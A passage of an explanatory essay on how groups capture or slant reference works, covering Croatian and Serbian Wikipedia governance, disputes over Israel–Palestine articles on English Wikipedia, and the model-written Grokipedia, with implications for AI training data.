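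Croatian Wikipedia improved after the removals. One editor told Kharazian's team that the new administrators welcomed the editor's article on minority languages in Croatia, which the old ones would never have allowed. But repairs were slow. The edition had basic rules for administrators by July 2022, while its blocking policy was still only a proposal that October. Between 2020 and early 2022, more than 200 editors made at least five edits each month. By July 2024, that number had fallen to about 135.

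### The contrast with Serbian Wikipedia

If the split into national editions caused the capture, Serbian and Bosnian Wikipedia should have been in similar danger. Kharazian and colleagues investigated why only the Croatian edition was captured. Between April and October 2022, they interviewed 15 people: five from Croatian Wikipedia, four from Serbian Wikipedia, five who worked across many editions, and one from English Wikipedia. They coded the transcripts line by line and grouped the codes into themes. They started without a hypothesis, so their explanation comes from the same interviews that support it.

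| Edition | Articles | Active editors a month | Devices used to read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serbian | 662,000 | 318 | 4 million |
| Croatian | 213,000 | 181 | 4 million |
| Serbo-Croatian | 457,000 | 40 | 2 million |
| Bosnian | 90,000 | 44 | 1 million |

*The figures for editors and devices are monthly averages since 2016.*

They found three conditions that together made capture possible. The first is the edition's value as a target, since people have little reason to capture an encyclopedia with few readers. The Croatian and Serbian editions both had a large audience and a community in which national stories mattered, while the Serbo-Croatian edition had neither. Search engines favored the national editions, and a Serbian editor called the shared one "a place for outcasts".

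The second condition is closed access to office. On Croatian Wikipedia, people rose through personal ties to the ruling group. A founder of Serbian Wikipedia, by contrast, described giving administrator powers to anyone who stayed and edited for a month, and bureaucrat powers after two months. Serbian Wikipedia ended up with more people able to step in when something went wrong, and their politics varied. One editor put the balance between liberals and right-wingers at "50-50". Shi and colleagues found that teams with this kind of mix wrote better articles.

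The third is personal rule in place of formal rules. Serbian Wikipedia had a procedure for removing an administrator who abused the position or lost the community's trust. Voters needed an account at least three months old with a minimum number of recent edits, which made it harder to win a vote with a batch of new fake accounts. Croatian Wikipedia's page on administrators still had no removal procedure in June 2021, though it quoted Wales advising people not to treat administrators as all-powerful.

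Serbian Wikipedia also had a local chapter, Wikimedia Serbia, a registered nonprofit that ran education and outreach projects. Chapters generally don't decide article content, but several interviewees thought the chapter's presence brought in new people and outside attention, so a takeover would have been harder to hide.

Kharazian and colleagues combined the conditions into a model of risk. If a project has little value as a target, the risk is low. For a valuable project, it depends on the other two:

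| | Personal rule | Formal rules |
|---|---|---|
| **Closed access to office** | High risk (Croatian) | Medium risk |
| **Open access to office** | Medium risk | Low risk (Serbian) |

Serbian Wikipedia had open access and formal rules, Croatian Wikipedia had neither, and no Wikipedia in the comparison had only one. The comparison therefore can't show which mattered more, or whether either would have been enough alone. Openness without rules may even be dangerous, since a founder who hands out powers after a month could give them to people who later form a cabal.

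Size is another possible explanation. Serbian has about 7.3 million native speakers and Croatian has 4.9 million. Serbian Wikipedia had three-quarters more active editors, but it had only about 44 per million speakers, compared with 37 for Croatian Wikipedia. Much of the difference in editor numbers may come from Serbian's larger population of speakers and not from Serbian Wikipedia's open offices. The figures also cover years when Croatian administrators were driving editors away, so the capture caused part of the gap.

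The interviews have limits. Interviewees were recalling events from up to two decades earlier, and the founder who credited Serbian Wikipedia's success to its early openness was describing a personal policy. None of the researchers spoke the languages fluently. They interviewed in English and used machine translation to check the themes against discussion pages. Two former Croatian administrators who reportedly played key roles did not reply, so the account comes mostly from people who saw the capture as a threat.

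### The Serbian bans of 2026

The contrast became less clear on March 30, 2026, when the Wikimedia Foundation banned at least six Serbian Wikipedia editors from all its projects. They included administrators and very active editors. *Six Serbian Wikipedia editors banned following controversy about political bias* (Bluerasberry, Bri and Oltrepier, 2026) reported that three other administrators gave up their powers soon afterward. The edition had just ten active administrators when the report was published.

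The Foundation gave no public reasons for the bans. The Serbian magazine *Vreme* had criticized the edition in 2024 for nationalist accounts of the Yugoslav wars, and another magazine, *Radar*, reported in 2025 that its articles on anti-corruption protests used pro-government language. The Foundation's 2021 assessment had also called Serbian Wikipedia susceptible to nationalist bias. These reports make political bias a likely reason. But an experienced Serbian editor told Bluerasberry and colleagues that the six did not appear to be connected and included both supporters and opponents of the government, which would make them unlike the Croatian group.

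If the six did distort articles, the 2023 finding could still be right in its narrow form, because a wiki can have biased articles without its governance being captured. Kharazian and colleagues acknowledged bias on all four editions and said that only the Croatian one had lost control of its elections, appeals and discipline. It is also possible that Serbian Wikipedia's safeguards had weakened after the interviews. Nobody outside the Foundation can check these possibilities, because the evidence is still private.

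Volunteers banned Kubura after a public discussion. The Foundation imposed the Serbian bans without explaining them, and Serbian editors protested in an open letter. An outside authority can act when a community can't, and secrecy may protect the people who gave evidence. But if the Foundation banned the wrong editors, no one outside it can find the mistake, and a community with ten administrators will struggle to replace those it lost.

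### Complaints about other editions

Editors have reported similar patterns elsewhere. On Azerbaijani Wikipedia, they complained of abusive blocks, false accounts and decisions made in private WhatsApp and Facebook groups, and linked these to distorted articles on the Armenian Genocide. The request for comment closed in July 2019 with the removal of one administrator. A steward, one of the volunteers elected to serve across all editions, acknowledged that the problems went deeper. Editors have made comparable complaints about the Japanese, Chechen and Hindi editions. The allegations vary in detail, and none has had an investigation like the Croatian one.

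On Chinese Wikipedia, the Foundation banned seven users from mainland China in September 2021 and took administrator powers from twelve more over what it called "infiltration concerns", according to ThePrint's *Wikipedia bans Chinese editors, pro-Beijing editors call it ‘well-calculated suppression’*. The accusations included meddling in administrator elections. Hong Kong Free Press' *Wikipedia bans 7 mainland Chinese power users over infiltration and exploitation* (2021) reported that a Foundation official also warned that someone could extort or persecute identifiable volunteers with access to personal information. The editors who lost their powers disputed the decision.

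In the model, formal rules lower the risk of capture, but a determined group can also exploit formal rules such as elections. Election rules would not protect a volunteer who faces threats at home, and the Croatian case offers little guidance on what to do in that situation because it involved no government pressure.

The Foundation has tried to spot trouble earlier. By late 2022 it had built a "Knowledge Integrity Risk Observatory" that lets communities monitor editions at risk, according to The Signpost (2024).

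### When editions disagree without a capture

Comparing language editions would have quickly exposed the Croatian article on Jasenovac, since four large editions called Jasenovac an extermination camp and the Croatian one did not. But editions often differ even when no group has taken control of one.

Creanga, Dinu and Dinu (2026), in *The Rashomon Wikipedia*, compared the Romanian, Hungarian and English articles on the Battle of Posada, fought in 1330 between Wallachia, in what is now Romania, and Hungary. Of the 119 sources the articles cited, only two appeared in more than one edition. The researchers had Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro model judge whether each citation supported a Romanian or a Hungarian version of events:

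| Edition | Supports the Romanian version | Supports the Hungarian version |
|---|---|---|
| Romanian | 91.1% | 2.2% |
| Hungarian | 23.1% | 25.0% |
| English | 31.8% | 0% |

The rest were neutral or contested. Two people checked the labels without seeing the model's answers, and their agreement with the model was substantial (a Cohen's kappa of 0.75 to 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

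The small overlap is partly due to language, since Romanian editors read Romanian historians. But because of it, an editor can follow every rule on sourcing and tone and still produce a one-sided article, and a reader who checks the footnotes will find that they support the text. Correcting the article takes someone who knows the other country's literature, and that person has little reason to contribute when that country has its own edition.

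The team also scored 29 older versions of articles on two other events. For two decades, the Russian article on the Soviet occupation of Bessarabia in 1940 barely mentioned deportations. The 2024 version mentioned them briefly and had moved sharply toward the Romanian account overall. Creanga and colleagues suggest that Russian editors became more critical of Soviet expansion after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, but they call this speculation. The scores are also rough, because they depend partly on the model's confidence in its label, which is not the same as how slanted the text is, and because each year rests on a single snapshot.

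In a last experiment, they asked a model to combine conflicting Romanian and Turkish claims about Vlad the Impaler's night attack on an Ottoman camp in 1462. When told only to summarize, the model often picked one side's version, and a second model scored the result 0.47 out of 1 for neutrality. When told to keep the disagreement and attribute each claim to its source, it scored 1.00. The test covered one event, and the second instruction asked for almost exactly what the second model was grading.

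That instruction would have been harmful on Jasenovac, because a model that faithfully reported every disagreement between the Croatian article of 2018 and the English one would have repeated the deniers' figures as one of two national views. Creanga and colleagues note that preserving a conflict between claims doesn't make them equally valid. The model would still need some way to learn that a small group controlled one of the two editions, which it could not have learned from the article's text.

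### Applying the three conditions to AI data

Kharazian and colleagues did not study AI datasets, so applying their model to one is an inference. In a hypothetical case, three volunteers maintain a list of trusted Croatian news sites that several chatbots use to decide what to retrieve. Each new chatbot that adopts the list makes it a more valuable target. If the maintainers choose their own successors, access to office is closed. If they can drop a newspaper without giving a reason, they rule personally. The list would then be in the model's high-risk cell, even if all three maintainers are currently honest.

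The Croatian case suggests some precautions. The maintainers could publish their reasons for every change and a procedure for replacing a maintainer. An outsider who reads Croatian could hear appeals. The fabricated checkuser data is a reason to keep the log of changes where the maintainers can't edit it. If people vote on sources, the Serbian rule on the age and activity of accounts would be a sensible minimum, although AI agents can now keep many accounts active for three months at little cost.

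The comparison partly fails because many AI datasets belong to companies, which don't need to capture what they already control, as xAI controls Grokipedia. A closer parallel would be a small team inside a company that departs from company policy without anyone noticing. Managers can also dismiss employees, so a long stalemate like the one on Croatian Wikipedia would be less likely, provided the managers wanted to end it.

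Openness is riskier for a dataset than for a wiki, because deleting a bad document does not fix a model that has already trained on it. Serbian Wikipedia gave real power to anyone who had helped for a month, but doing the same would be reckless with a list of sources for a popular chatbot. A developer could let anyone propose or challenge a source and still restrict who makes the final change.

Capture of a dataset would also be harder to notice. Croatians could read the Jasenovac article, compare it with the English one and complain to a newspaper, and they still needed most of a decade to get it fixed. People who use a chatbot usually can't inspect its list of sources. On the other hand, developers can abandon an open dataset, or copy it and maintain their own version. Croatian editors could also move to the Serbo-Croatian edition, but they couldn't take their readers with them.

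Removing the group did not correct models already trained on a 2018 snapshot, which included the article that called Jasenovac a labor camp. A developer building a new training set can use a later snapshot, but should check its articles on contested history against other language editions, since the repairs took years and editors may not have fixed every article.

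## The Israel–Palestine articles on English Wikipedia

Croatian Wikipedia had few written rules, and a group of friends held most of its official positions. English Wikipedia has far more rules and editors, and it regulates the articles on Israel and Palestine more tightly than almost any others. Supporters of each side still accuse the other of taking over the subject.

The pressure rose sharply after October 7, 2023, when the Palestinian group Hamas led an attack on Israel that killed nearly 1,200 people and took another 250 hostage, according to Israeli officials. GBH's *A question of intent* (2025) reported that by September 2025, Israel's campaign in Gaza had killed more than 64,000 people, according to Gaza health authorities, and driven almost all of the territory's two million residents from their homes.

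### The special restrictions

The Arbitration Committee first set special rules for this subject in 2008 and has tightened them several times since. If Ana and Ben left the Velm for an article about Gaza, they would notice these differences:

- Each would need an account at least 30 days old with at least 500 edits before editing at all.
- Each could make one revert a day on an article, where the usual limit is three.
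- A single administrator could ban either of them from the whole subject. Editors call this a topic ban, and someone under one can still edit articles about rivers.
- Since January 2025, either could receive a "balanced editing restriction", which caps edits on the conflict at a third of the person's total over any 30 days. Ana would have to make at least 100 edits elsewhere to make 50 on Gaza.

The 500-edit minimum keeps out people who open a new account to win one argument, but also a historian who opens one to correct a date. Determined people can get past it by making trivial edits, which count toward the minimum. A March 2025 study by the Anti-Defamation League, *Editing for Hate*, describes an editor who added a "+" to "LGBTQ" in hundreds of places. In December 2024 the committee accused several pro-Palestinian editors of "encouraging other users to game" the minimum, according to The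 Jerusalem Post. Editors can also use trivial edits to get around the balanced editing restriction.

### The January 2025 decision

Administrators referred the disputes to the committee in 2024 because the same editors kept reporting one another. The committee closed the case on January 23, 2025, and banned eight editors from the subject indefinitely. Press reports described six as pro-Palestinian and two as pro-Israel.

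Most of the evidence came from the public record of these people's activity on the site. According to The Times of Israel's *Edit wars over Israel spur rare ban of 8 Wikipedia editors*, the misconduct included repeatedly overriding other people's revisions, unilaterally closing a debate to lock in a change, insulting opponents and misrepresenting sources. The committee also found that people running several accounts were causing "significant disruption".

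Bri (2025), in *Palestine-Israel articles 5 has closed*, reports that the Arbitration Committee voted 8–6 against banning one of the pro-Israel editors from the whole site, then adopted a suspended ban. A complaint within the following 12 months could bring the full ban into force, according to Jewish Journal's *Wikipedia's Supreme Court Topic Bans 8 Editors from Israel-Palestine Area* (2025).

A ratio of six to two doesn't show that the committee favored a side. It could reflect who misbehaved, who was most active, or whom opponents reported most often. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would need to count everyone who edits the subject and sample their conduct.

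The decision removed editors but did not change the text they had written. This restraint has a good reason, since few people would want fifteen volunteers to issue binding rulings on the history of Zionism. But the reason is weaker when an editor has misrepresented sources. Arbitrators must compare a passage with its source to establish that, so they know that at least one passage was wrong and have grounds to suspect others.

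When an editor repeatedly copies text from copyrighted works, Wikipedia volunteers check that person's past contributions one by one. They could do the same for editors who misrepresent sources, without asking the committee to rule on content. However, the copyright reviews have a years-long backlog.

### The "Gaza genocide" article

English Wikipedia's article on whether Israel committed genocide in Gaza was at first called "Allegations of genocide in the 2023 Israeli attack on Gaza". In July 2024, after two months of debate, editors renamed it "Gaza genocide". In November they added it to the site's list of genocides.

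An article's title doesn't have to determine what its first sentence says. Wikipedia's policy on titles generally prefers the name most common in reliable sources, even if that name implies a judgment, as "Boston Massacre" does. For at least a year after the title changed, editors kept an opening that attributed the charge of genocide. A copy of the article from August 2025, preserved as Cliffipedia's *Gaza genocide*, begins "According to a", and the full sentence attributed the conclusion to a United Nations committee, human rights groups and scholars. By early November, the opening had dropped the attribution and described the Gaza genocide as Israel's intentional and systematic destruction of the Palestinian people in the Gaza Strip.

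Jimmy Wales objected on the discussion page that month, writing that the article stated a "highly contested" claim in Wikipedia's own voice. He called the article a particularly bad example of a wider neutrality problem and suggested that it open by saying that governments, NGOs and legal bodies had either made or rejected the charge. An administrator had locked the article several days earlier because of an edit war, and some headlines wrongly credited Wales with the lock. Wales was writing for himself, and being a co-founder gives him no special power over what articles say.

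Many editors disagreed with Wales. They replied that they had already argued the question at length, that he had not engaged with the sources, and that his wording gave governments the same weight as scholars. Some saw his comment as an attempt to use his position to pressure them.

Both sides cited the neutrality policy but disagreed about whose views carry due weight. A common starting point is the Genocide Convention of 1948, which defines genocide as certain acts, such as killing members of a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, committed with intent to destroy the group in whole or in part. People mainly disagree about intent, and few dispute that Israel killed many thousands of Palestinians.

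The editors' best argument is that Wikipedia normally gives most weight to academic work in the relevant field. In August 2025 the International Association of Genocide Scholars resolved that Israel's conduct met the legal definition of genocide. In The Forward's *Is Wikipedia a cesspool of antisemitism?*, the historian Shira Klein writes of a growing consensus and praises Wikipedia's volunteers for compiling more than 200 statements on the question by scholars, human rights agencies, courts and others.

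The measurements of this consensus are rough, however. Of those who voted on the association's resolution, 86 percent supported it, but only about 28 percent of members voted. The volunteers' list covers people who chose to speak publicly, and they may differ from those who didn't. One researcher, asked to name a respected colleague who doubted that it was genocide, could not name one, according to Common Dreams' *Israel is committing genocide in Gaza*. That answer describes one person's professional circle and depends on whom the researcher respects. Some historians and lawyers reject the charge, and the level of agreement may differ among specialists in genocide, international law and war.

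The International Court of Justice has not decided whether Israel has committed genocide. In January 2024 it ordered Israel to take steps to prevent genocidal acts, but this was a preliminary order in the case brought by South Africa. In March 2026 Paraguay asked to intervene with its own reading of the Genocide Convention, including the meaning of genocide, according to the NUS Centre for International Law's *ICT Bulletin Issue 5* (2026). A United Nations commission of inquiry concluded in September 2025 that Israel had committed genocide, but it is an investigative body whose findings are not binding.

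Someone who agrees with Wales can argue that an encyclopedia shouldn't give a verdict while the court is still hearing the case. The editors can point to the Armenian genocide as a strong counterexample. Wikipedia states it as fact because historians do, even though Turkey denies that it was a genocide and no international court has convicted anyone of it. But historians have had a century to study the archives on the Armenian case, and the scholarship on Gaza is much younger.

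Israel and its main ally, the United States, reject the accusation of genocide, while South Africa and other states make it. Governments have obvious interests here, and counting those on each side would make an encyclopedia's wording depend on diplomacy. Wales's proposed wording was weak because it put governments first and left out scholars. His objection doesn't depend on that wording, though. Editors could have written that a UN commission and many genocide scholars have concluded that Israel committed genocide, that Israel denies it, and that the International Court of Justice has yet to rule.

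Resolving the disagreement therefore depends on knowing what share of qualified experts dissent. If very few do, attributing the charge wrongly suggests doubt, but if a serious minority does, stating it as fact hides a dispute that editors are required to describe under the neutrality policy. A survey of randomly chosen scholars in each relevant field, with a high response rate, would do much to settle this, and it would take little work compared with the hours volunteers have already spent. Until someone runs one, the attributed version is probably safer, since it gives readers the same evidence and would stay accurate however the court rules.

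Editors sometimes settle such disputes in the text. In June 2024, Wikipedia had two articles on the same event at the Nuseirat refugee camp in Gaza. One covered an Israeli hostage rescue and relied on Israel's account, while the other covered a massacre and relied on figures from Gaza's health ministry. Editors merged the articles in January 2025 as "Nuseirat rescue and massacre".

### What the Anti-Defamation League measured

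The most detailed accusations of organized bias come from the ADL, which has a stake in the dispute. In 2024, Wikipedia editors restricted its use as a source on the conflict, and in January 2025 ADL (2025) said that several of the newly banned editors had campaigned to undermine its credibility. The ADL produced *Editing for Hate* with Builders for Tomorrow and urged search engines and developers of language models to give Wikipedia less weight on Jews, Israel and the Middle East. Its accusations could still be right despite its stake, and most of its figures come from public records that anyone can check.

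For the 2025 study, ADL researchers looked for people who edited the same articles about Israel, Jews or Palestinians within a short time of one another. They identified 30 "bad-faith editors" this way and compared them with three other groups of 30: the most active editors of the article on the Gaza war, the most active editors on Chinese–American relations, and a random sample of Wikipedia's 5,000 most active editors.

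| Group | Messages mentioning one another, 12 months | Edits within an hour of one another, 12 months | Same, 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected editors | 1,012 | 19,605 | 71,855 |
| Gaza war article | 234 | 16,063 | 45,925 |
| China–US relations | 36 | 815 | 4,961 |
| Random busy editors | 6 | 42 | 486 |

The ADL treats closely timed edits as evidence of coordination, but it chose the 30 suspected editors by the timing of their edits, so they were bound to score high. The Gaza war group, which the ADL considers genuine, scored nearly as high over the last 12 months. Over ten years, the suspected group made about 1.6 times as many closely timed edits as the Gaza war group but more than twice as many edits in total, so closely timed edits were a smaller share of its activity. Editors who watch the same articles get the same alerts and read the same news, which is enough to bring them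 to a page in the same hour.

The messages are better evidence. The suspected editors mentioned one another more than four times as often as the Gaza war group did. But the ADL counted messages on public discussion pages, where editors are supposed to talk to each other, and the count doesn't show whether the suspected editors were planning votes or arguing about footnotes.

The Wikimedia Foundation disputed the report's conclusions. Klein's criticism carries particular weight because she co-wrote the 2023 essay that exposed distortions in the articles on Jews in Poland, which the ADL cited as evidence. She argues that bias under Wikipedia's rules would mean editors repeatedly contradicting peer-reviewed work, and that the ADL never showed this. She also checked one of the ADL's examples, in which an editor had deleted a line about Palestinian groups that seek Israel's destruction. The ADL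 presented the deletion as suspicious, but the edit history shows that the editor objected to the grammar, others reworded the line, and it was back within two days. Klein has strong views on Israel and the ADL, but readers can check her account of this example in the public edit history.

### Edits that outlast their author

In its follow-up, *Damage Done*, published on October 15, 2026, the ADL asked a more useful question about what happens to an editor's work after a ban.

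Its researchers examined one editor's changes to six articles: "Israel", "Hamas", "Zionism", "Jews", "Gaza war" and "October 7 attacks". The committee had banned this editor from the subject in January 2025, and the editor later lost access to the whole site. Edelson (2026) reports in *טבח ה-7 באוקטובר, חמאס ומשפחת ביבס*, a Hebrew article for the news site ynet, that 346 of the 382 edits the researchers could check (91 percent) were still in place in August 2026. Edelson notes that this doesn't mean each edit was wrong.

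The 91 percent figure lacks a baseline. It would be remarkable if only 50 percent of an experienced editor's work on these articles usually survived that long, but if 90 percent usually does, neither the ban nor the editor's politics made a difference. The researchers could have run the same count for one of the banned pro-Israel editors and for a few editors nobody has accused. It would also help to know how many of the 346 edits changed the meaning of a sentence, since some may have fixed dates or commas.

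The ADL's individual examples are stronger evidence for its case than the percentage. On October 10, 2023, an editor moved most of the material on Hamas's antisemitism, use of human shields and human rights abuses from the article on Hamas to a separate one called "Criticism of Hamas". The main article was getting nearly a million views a day, while the separate one got only thousands. Wikipedia's neutrality policy discourages separating material according to whether it is favorable, so the complaint is fair under the site's own rules.

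In another case Edelson describes, the banned editor cut about 17,000 characters from the article on the Gaza war in November 2023, including descriptions of burned and bound victims and testimony about sexual violence, and cut about 7,400 more two days later. The remaining text described these acts as things attackers had "reportedly" done. In March 2024, a UN envoy found reasonable grounds to believe that sexual violence, including rape, took place during the attack. Even if the article was too long, due weight would call for restoring at least a sourced summary. The ADL says nobody has restored the forensic evidence.

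The article "Zionism" is harder to judge. Its introduction, citing several historians, said that Zionists wanted a state with "as few Palestinian Arabs as possible". Critics consider this a hostile summary of a varied movement, and defenders reply that it is what those historians found. In February 2025 an administrator froze discussion of the sentence for a year. This prevented another round of the same argument, but it also kept editors from revising the sentence in response to new evidence. The main wording remained after the freeze ended.

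The follow-up study also identified 19 accounts that it says still shape the subject, eight from the original group and 11 new ones. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Wikipedia kept 91% of banned editor's Israel-related edits, ADL finds*, the new accounts had made the latest edit on 144 of 229 articles. Someone who corrects a comma in a long article makes the latest edit but writes almost none of the text, so Israel National News' *ADL* (2026) is wrong to repeat the claim that the latest edit is "effectively the page's current text". On articles about sexual violence on October 7 and their discussion pages, the accounts made 832 of 9,576 edits, or about 9 percent. They may have had more influence than that suggests, since the ADL counted at least 89 reverts in defense of a skeptical framing, though the count doesn't show whether that framing fits the sources.

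### Canvassing and the ban on Larry Sanger

There is direct evidence of coordinated editing on both sides. In 2008, leaked emails from CAMERA, a pro-Israel media watchdog, revealed a plan for supporters to edit unrelated subjects until they became administrators, then use their powers against pro-Palestinian editors. At least five people received lifetime bans. In January 2024, Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee reported on its noticeboard that one or more banned editors had been recruiting others since at least October 2023 to promote a pro-Israel view.

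The best-documented pro-Palestinian case involves Tech for Palestine, an advocacy group that ran a Wikipedia channel on Discord. In April 2025 the committee banned two editors from the site after reviewing a 244-page dossier on the channel, according to Jewish Journal's *Wikipedia's Supreme Court Bans Two Editors for Offsite Misconduct* (2025). Some editors called the decision slow and "toothless". A conservative estimate put the group's work at 260 edits on 114 articles. The ADL attributes more than a million edits to the 30 editors it suspects, so the proven coordination is a small fraction of what it alleges.

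These groups broke Wikipedia's rule against canvassing, which allows editors to announce a discussion in neutral terms to people with mixed views, but not to recruit voters based on their opinions.

Editors cited that rule in June 2026 when they banned Sanger indefinitely. He had returned to the site in September 2025 with nine proposals for reform. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Cofounder Larry Sanger Banned From Site for 'Canvassing'* reports that editors found he had called on followers outside Wikipedia to influence its content, and quotes the complaint that he was trying to start a "pressure group within Wikipedia".

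Sanger denies canvassing. He says the ban was punishment for an initiative to protect "currently disfavoured views and groups", including Jewish and pro-Israel views, and calls the process a "kangaroo court" (Bandler, 2026, *Wikipedia bans co-founder indefinitely for promoting 'anti-bias initiative'*).

Much of this can be checked. Sanger promoted his initiative openly, under his own name, unlike the people in the Discord channel. If his posts directed sympathizers to particular discussions and dormant accounts then turned up to vote, editors had a good case for banning him. If he only invited people to join Wikipedia and argue for reform, an indefinite ban looks harsh. Either way, the editors who decided belonged to the community he was accusing of bias, so his supporters were unlikely to accept the result. A decision by a panel of editors with no history of conflict with him would have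 been easier to defend.

### Pressure from Congress and others

The ADL's first study had political effects. Twenty-three members of Congress from both parties signed a letter about it. The Jerusalem Post also lists a House Oversight Committee investigation and inquiries by the Justice Department and the Senate Commerce Committee. In April 2025 the acting US attorney in Washington questioned the Wikimedia Foundation's tax-exempt status. In August the House investigators asked the foundation for records, including the names and IP addresses of editors whom the Arbitration Committee had disciplined.

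Congress has a legitimate interest in whether foreign governments or organized groups are manipulating a reference work that millions of people and many AI systems rely on. It could investigate this using general information about how Wikipedia detects manipulation. Naming the editors is harder to justify, because most use pseudonyms and many would stop writing about the conflict if a hostile politician might learn who they are. The Foundation has rarely disclosed such information. In the first half of 2025, it received 30 requests for user data and disclosed some data in response to one, according to The Signpost.

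Private groups have also tried to identify editors. Columbia Journalism Review, citing The Forward, noted that the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, planned to do so using facial recognition and a database of hacked usernames and passwords. The New York Times' *Wikipedia Is Battling for the Soul of the Internet* (2026) reports that repressive governments in other countries have sent some volunteer editors to penal colonies.

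In November 2026 Tech for Palestine published its own account, *Israel Is Attacking Wikipedia*, which presents the ADL, Heritage, Congress and wealthy donors as parts of one pressure campaign. The group has as clear a stake as the ADL does, and its diagram of the campaign mixes documented links with what it labels "plans, intended or inferred effects".

### How to tell manipulation from a majority

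An article that leans one way could be the work of a coordinated group, the honest view of most editors, or a response to threats. Some evidence would help separate these explanations:

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinated manipulation | Private requests for particular edits or votes, followed by those edits; several accounts on one device | Equally active editors with no private contact behave the same way |
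| Ordinary majority opinion | Uninvolved editors, or experts who don't know who wrote the text, reach the same result from the same sources | The result changes once recruited votes are removed, or the text contradicts its sources |
| Outside pressure | Wording changes after a threat, with no new source or argument; editors leave or stop talking | Changes follow new publications |

Before and after its 2025 study, the ADL measured the activity of the 30 editors it had identified. Messages between them on their personal discussion pages fell from 501 to 23, closely timed edits fell by 88 percent, and total edits fell by 27 percent. The ADL concludes that coordination has "gone quiet". But editors who had never coordinated might also stop messaging each other after a national organization called them a conspiracy and Congress asked for their names. The bans also removed several members of the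 group, and the October 2025 ceasefire left less news to write about. If messages among the Gaza war group also fell sharply over the same period, that would suggest the cause was the ceasefire or a general caution among editors. Private messages arranging edits would be evidence of hidden coordination.

For "Gaza genocide", the timing mostly fits the majority explanation. Editors dropped the attribution between late August and early November 2025, when the genocide scholars and the UN commission reported. The timing doesn't rule out canvassed votes, and testing for those would require checking how participants found the discussions.

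### What a snapshot keeps

A developer who collected "Gaza genocide" on three dates would have three different claims:

| Date | Title | Status of the charge |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Allegations of genocide in the 2023 Israeli attack on Gaza | Allegation |
| August 2025 | Gaza genocide | Conclusion attributed to named bodies and experts |
| November 2025 | Gaza genocide | Fact |

A model trained on only one of these cannot learn from the article that the wording changed, and a model trained on all three may learn conflicting answers without learning which is newest. The Cliffipedia copy is a small example of how old wording can last, since it will keep attributing the charge whatever Wikipedia's editors decide.

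A snapshot also doesn't show sanctions, so the text of "Hamas" looks the same whether its main author is in good standing or banned for life. If the ADL's 91 percent is typical, a developer who waits for a ban and then takes a fresh copy gets nearly the same article. Comparing language editions would have exposed the Croatian article on Jasenovac, but it helps less here because other editions have their own slants. Hebrew Wikipedia changed "occupation" to "rule" in the title of its article on the West Bank in 2021, and Arabic Wikipedia put its logo in the colors of the Palestinian flag in December 2023.

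A better approach is to use the edit history. Software can trace each surviving sentence to the account that added it, so a developer could list the text that sanctioned editors wrote and have people check it against its sources, starting with text from editors who had misrepresented sources before. Deleting all of it automatically would be a mistake, because much of it is probably accurate and removing it could bias an article in the opposite direction. Tracing surviving text also doesn't show what an editor removed, such as the 17,000 characters missing from "Gaza war", so a reviewer would have to look for large deletions separately.

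## Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by a language model

Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia on October 27, 2025, as a rival to Wikipedia, which Musk has called "Wokepedia" (Adair, 2026, *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*). xAI's language model, Grok, writes nearly every sentence on the site, chooses the articles' sources, and accepts or rejects corrections. On Wikipedia, by contrast, anyone can look up which account wrote a disputed sentence.

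### How Grok builds and changes an article

Musk said on a podcast that his team had told Grok to go through the million most popular Wikipedia articles and "add, modify and delete", as Tuquero (2025) reported for the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Wikipedia's license allows this kind of reuse.

At launch Grokipedia had 885,279 articles. *What did Elon change?*, a study by Cornell Tech researchers, found that about 56 percent of the articles it collected carried Wikipedia's license. On average, these were 90 percent similar to the Wikipedia originals. Grok had rewritten the others more heavily, and they were often on more sensitive subjects.

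The site has changed a lot since then. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026) found that the average length of articles on 1,394 politicians fell from about 15,500 words in the first version to 6,500 in version 0.2, which xAI released in November 2025. By August 2026 the site had more than six million articles. Findings from the first weeks may therefore not describe what a reader or a chatbot finds there now.

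Readers can't edit an article, but they can highlight a passage and suggest a change through a form. Grok reviews the suggestions, and a public log on each article lists them as "in review", "approved", "rejected" or "implemented". If Ben wanted Grokipedia's article on the Velm to mention the fisheries agency's objection, the model that had left it out would also decide whether to add it.

### What the articles cite

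About 6 percent of Grokipedia's citations, or 2.6 million, go to sources that Wikipedia's editors have deprecated or rated generally unreliable, according to DiResta. That is roughly twice Wikipedia's share. The Cornell Tech researchers also compared the articles Grok had rewritten with their Wikipedia counterparts. Grokipedia's version was 3.2 times as likely to cite at least one generally unreliable source and 13 times as likely to cite a blacklisted one. On controversial subjects, nearly 22 percent of Grokipedia's articles cited a blacklisted site, compared with 2 percent of Wikipedia's.

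These ratios make the difference look somewhat larger than it is. Grokipedia's articles cite about twice as many sources, so they would be more likely to include a bad one even if Grok chose as carefully as Wikipedia's editors do. The blacklist also blocks most such links on Wikipedia, which keeps Wikipedia's share near zero.

The ratings come from the community whose judgment Musk disputes, so a supporter of Grokipedia could object to them. The researchers partly addressed this objection by also using a separate set of reliability scores, which likewise showed Grokipedia relying less on reliable sources. Some of the citations are hard to defend under any rating system. Indicator's *Grokipedia cites a Nazi forum and fringe conspiracy websites* gives examples.

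Studies disagree on whether Grokipedia relies more on academic sources than Wikipedia does. The Cornell Tech study found that Grokipedia relied more on academic, government and user-generated sources, while Wikipedia relied more on news. But according to *Is Grokipedia Right-Leaning?* (Eibl, Coppolillo and colleagues, 2026), *Epistemic Substitution* (Mehdizadeh and Hilbert, 2025) found that Grokipedia relied less on peer-reviewed work. The two studies may have sampled different articles or defined "academic" differently.

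The largest peer-reviewed comparison is Yasseri and Mohammadi's *How Similar Are Grokipedia and Wikipedia?* (2025), later published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They matched 17,790 of the 20,000 most-edited pages on English Wikipedia with Grokipedia articles, then compared the vocabulary, readability, structure, references and meaning of each pair.

The Grokipedia articles fell into two groups, one that stayed close to Wikipedia in content and style and one that diverged sharply. In the second group, Grokipedia's frequently cited news outlets were further to the right than Wikipedia's. This shift was mainly in articles on history and religion and on literature and art, so a check limited to articles about politicians and elections would have missed most of it. But an outlet's politics are only a rough guide to an article's slant, because a right-leaning newspaper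 can be the best source for a particular fact.

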